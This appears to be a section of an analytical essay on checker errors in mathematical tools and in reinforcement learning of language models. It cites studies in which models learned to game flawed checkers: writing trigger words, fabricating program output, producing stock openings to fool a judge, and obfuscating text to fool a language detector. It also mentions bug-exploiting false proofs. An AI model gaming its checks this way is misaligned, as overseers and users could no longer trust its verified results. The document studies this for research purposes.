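Nobody can measure how often two very reliable checkers fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures are extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one invalid proof in a billion gets past both proof checkers, someone would need to test them on about three billion invalid proofs that resemble the ones people will actually submit.

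Even true independence protects only against accidents, not against a proof like Kumar's false Collatz disproof, which exploited a different bug in each checker.

### When the verdict guides the model

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, so it depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and 1% of a model's wrong answers contain it. The false acceptance rate is then at least 1%. If developers train the model with this checker, the word may spread to every answer, which would raise the rate to 100% even though the checker has not changed.

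Selection has the same effect without any training, as in AlphaEvolve's searches. The contrast is even greater with a proof checker, because its false acceptance rate on honest proofs may be too small to measure, while a proof built around a known bug will pass every time.

### The factor J

Checker errors are easier to analyse when they are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on its wording or on the problem. A model can't learn to cause such errors, so f and r stay fixed during training.

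In GRPO, a widely used training method, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The method then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A right answer earns 1 − r on average, and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

J = 1 − f − r.

If the model is right with probability a, its average reward is f + aJ. A right answer is therefore (1 − a)J above the average, and a wrong answer is aJ below it. With a perfect checker, these distances would be 1 − a and a, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which affects the speed of learning but not its direction.)

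A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that decides by coin toss has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than right ones, and training makes the model worse. The checker with 1% false acceptance and 10% false rejection has J = 0.89, so it should slow training only slightly.

Two checkers with the same J can differ in how often the answers they accept are right. Swapping the two rates, to 10% false acceptance and 1% false rejection, leaves J at 0.89. But for the model that is right 1% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 48% to 9%.

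*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory on Python programming problems by randomly reversing the verdicts of a test program. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 12.8% of the problems before training. The table shows its results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| False acceptance | False rejection | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
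| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was only slightly negative. The theory also predicts that every positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy, though training with a checker at J = 0.5 would take roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. The runs were too short to test this.

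At J = 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to their theory of the last stage of training, but that part of the theory predicts better results with the checker that makes no false rejections, which did worse. Dividing the rewards by their spread explains the result better. When a checker rejects most right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a weak model earns very few rewards. The spread is then small, so dividing by it makes each reward count for more. At the model's starting accuracy, the theory predicts that the model will learn more than twice as fast with this checker as with the one that accepts 70% of wrong answers.

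### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with errors that follow a pattern. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always tell whether the answer is right, and added errors to the checker's verdicts. The table shows how often each model was right on new sums after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo3-7B 16.2%.

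| Error added to the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
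| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The models avoided the LaTeX error when they stopped using the bracket. But when the checker accepted wrong answers that followed a pattern, both models learned the pattern and ended up much less accurate.

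Models rewarded for writing "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly still did the sum correctly. But once nearly every answer earned a reward, correct answers no longer scored above average, and learning stalled. Models rewarded for writing "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output. In one example, the made-up answer was about −33.05, when the correct answer was 79.637. Rewarding the word also rewarded making up output, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

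The team then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was initially and whether it tended to appear in right or wrong answers. "To the result" was common and usually appeared in right answers, and accuracy levelled off at about 68%. "Reason step by" was just as common but tended to appear in wrong answers. The model eventually repeated its instructions again and again, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in wrong answers but was rarer. The model never adopted it and reached 89% accuracy.

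A checker with a low false acceptance rate at the start of training can still lead to worse models. One checker accepted near misses both above and below the right answer, while another accepted them on only one side. The second accepted fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Its rewards probably pushed them towards always guessing too high or always guessing too low.

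Even a very strict tolerance can keep a model from improving. Egashira and colleagues also trained a model that already followed instructions well, and found that its accuracy fell when the checker accepted answers that were close but wrong. Accuracy stayed the same only when the tolerance was 1 part in 10,000. The answer checker that passes 10,001 for 10,000 has the same tolerance, so it could stop a model from learning to calculate with decimals.

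Models can often work around false rejections. In one test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, which at first included nearly all the right ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection program. Both then learned the arithmetic. But if the checker rejects every right answer in some area of mathematics, a model can't work around this and will learn nothing in that area.

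Using an exact checker for one step in every ten was enough to prevent most of the stalling, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it for one step in every two. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

These were artificial errors in simple sums, though the pattern was the same with a 32-billion-parameter model. Similar problems occur with real checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a model trained against a language-model judge that stock openings could fool. Eventually, 94% of the model's responses were just "Thought Process:".

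### Experiments that found little harm

Gupta and Joshi also describe training runs that succeeded despite very unreliable checkers. In one, the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, which corresponds to J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of competition problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. So J alone doesn't determine how much noise a particular model can tolerate.

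False acceptances by real checkers can be harmless too. In a study of incomplete tests for Python programs, they raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. They did not become more common over 800 steps, which suggests that the model never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests. False rejections by a real answer checker did moderate harm. The average score after training was 51.8 with these errors and 54.5 when a second model corrected most of them.

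Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21 points on one benchmark when trained with random rewards, even though random rewards have J = 0, which predicts no learning. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark's problems. Improvement on a benchmark the model has already seen is poor evidence that the checker was good.

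If a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, developers can train a model on the rejections alone. Xu and colleagues, who measured the sample tests for programs, did this with Qwen3-4B. On average over five benchmarks, the model then solved 52.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 48.9% after ordinary GRPO.

### The cases compared

Like these artificial errors, the errors in mathematical tools include both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and a search can exploit only some of them.

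| Tool | Error | Could a user see it? | Could a search exploit it? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica's determinants | Wrong integers | Not directly | Yes, when looking for counterexamples | Maple and a proven theorem |
| Sage's determinants | No answer | Yes | No | A computation that never ended |
| Maple and Mathematica's special functions | Wrong values and formulas | Rarely | Possibly | A reference handbook |
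| Answer checkers | Mostly false rejections | Not from an average score | Yes, where they accept near misses | Answers with a known verdict |
| AlphaEvolve's scoring programs | Scores that were too good | Only if they broke a known limit | Yes | Known answers and limits |
| Maple's rules for the ζ(3) proof | Missing conditions | Yes, in Coq | No, because Coq checked each step | Coq |
| Rocq's kernel | Accepted proofs of False | No | Yes | An AI search |
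| Lean's kernel and nanoda | Accepted a false disproof | No | Yes | A much shorter proof of False |
| Lean statements | Differed from the intended problem | Only by careful reading | Yes | Readers, automatic checks and very easy proofs |

The formula for an accepted answer is most useful for answer checkers, because people can measure their error rates on thousands of ordinary responses. It is less useful for Mathematica's determinants, where the error rate depended heavily on the matrix and nobody outside Wolfram knew how. For proof kernels, the important question is whether the proof's author, human or AI, had any reason to look for a bug.

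False rejections can be hard to notice. A person whose correct proof fails will usually investigate, but nobody reviews each of the thousands of responses behind a benchmark score. False rejections by Hugging Face's old checker distorted a whole ranking.

A search that exploits an error can also help reveal it. AlphaEvolve pushed its scores so far that they broke a proven limit, and a claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract experts. Errors in less ambitious results would be harder to catch. A wrong proof of a minor lemma, or a record that improves in the seventh decimal place because of rounding, breaks no known limit, and few people would have a reason to check it.

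Most of the silent errors in the table were found because they conflicted with something already known, such as a theorem or a handbook value. Research problems often have no such reference point, so the known cases probably underrepresent errors in new mathematics.
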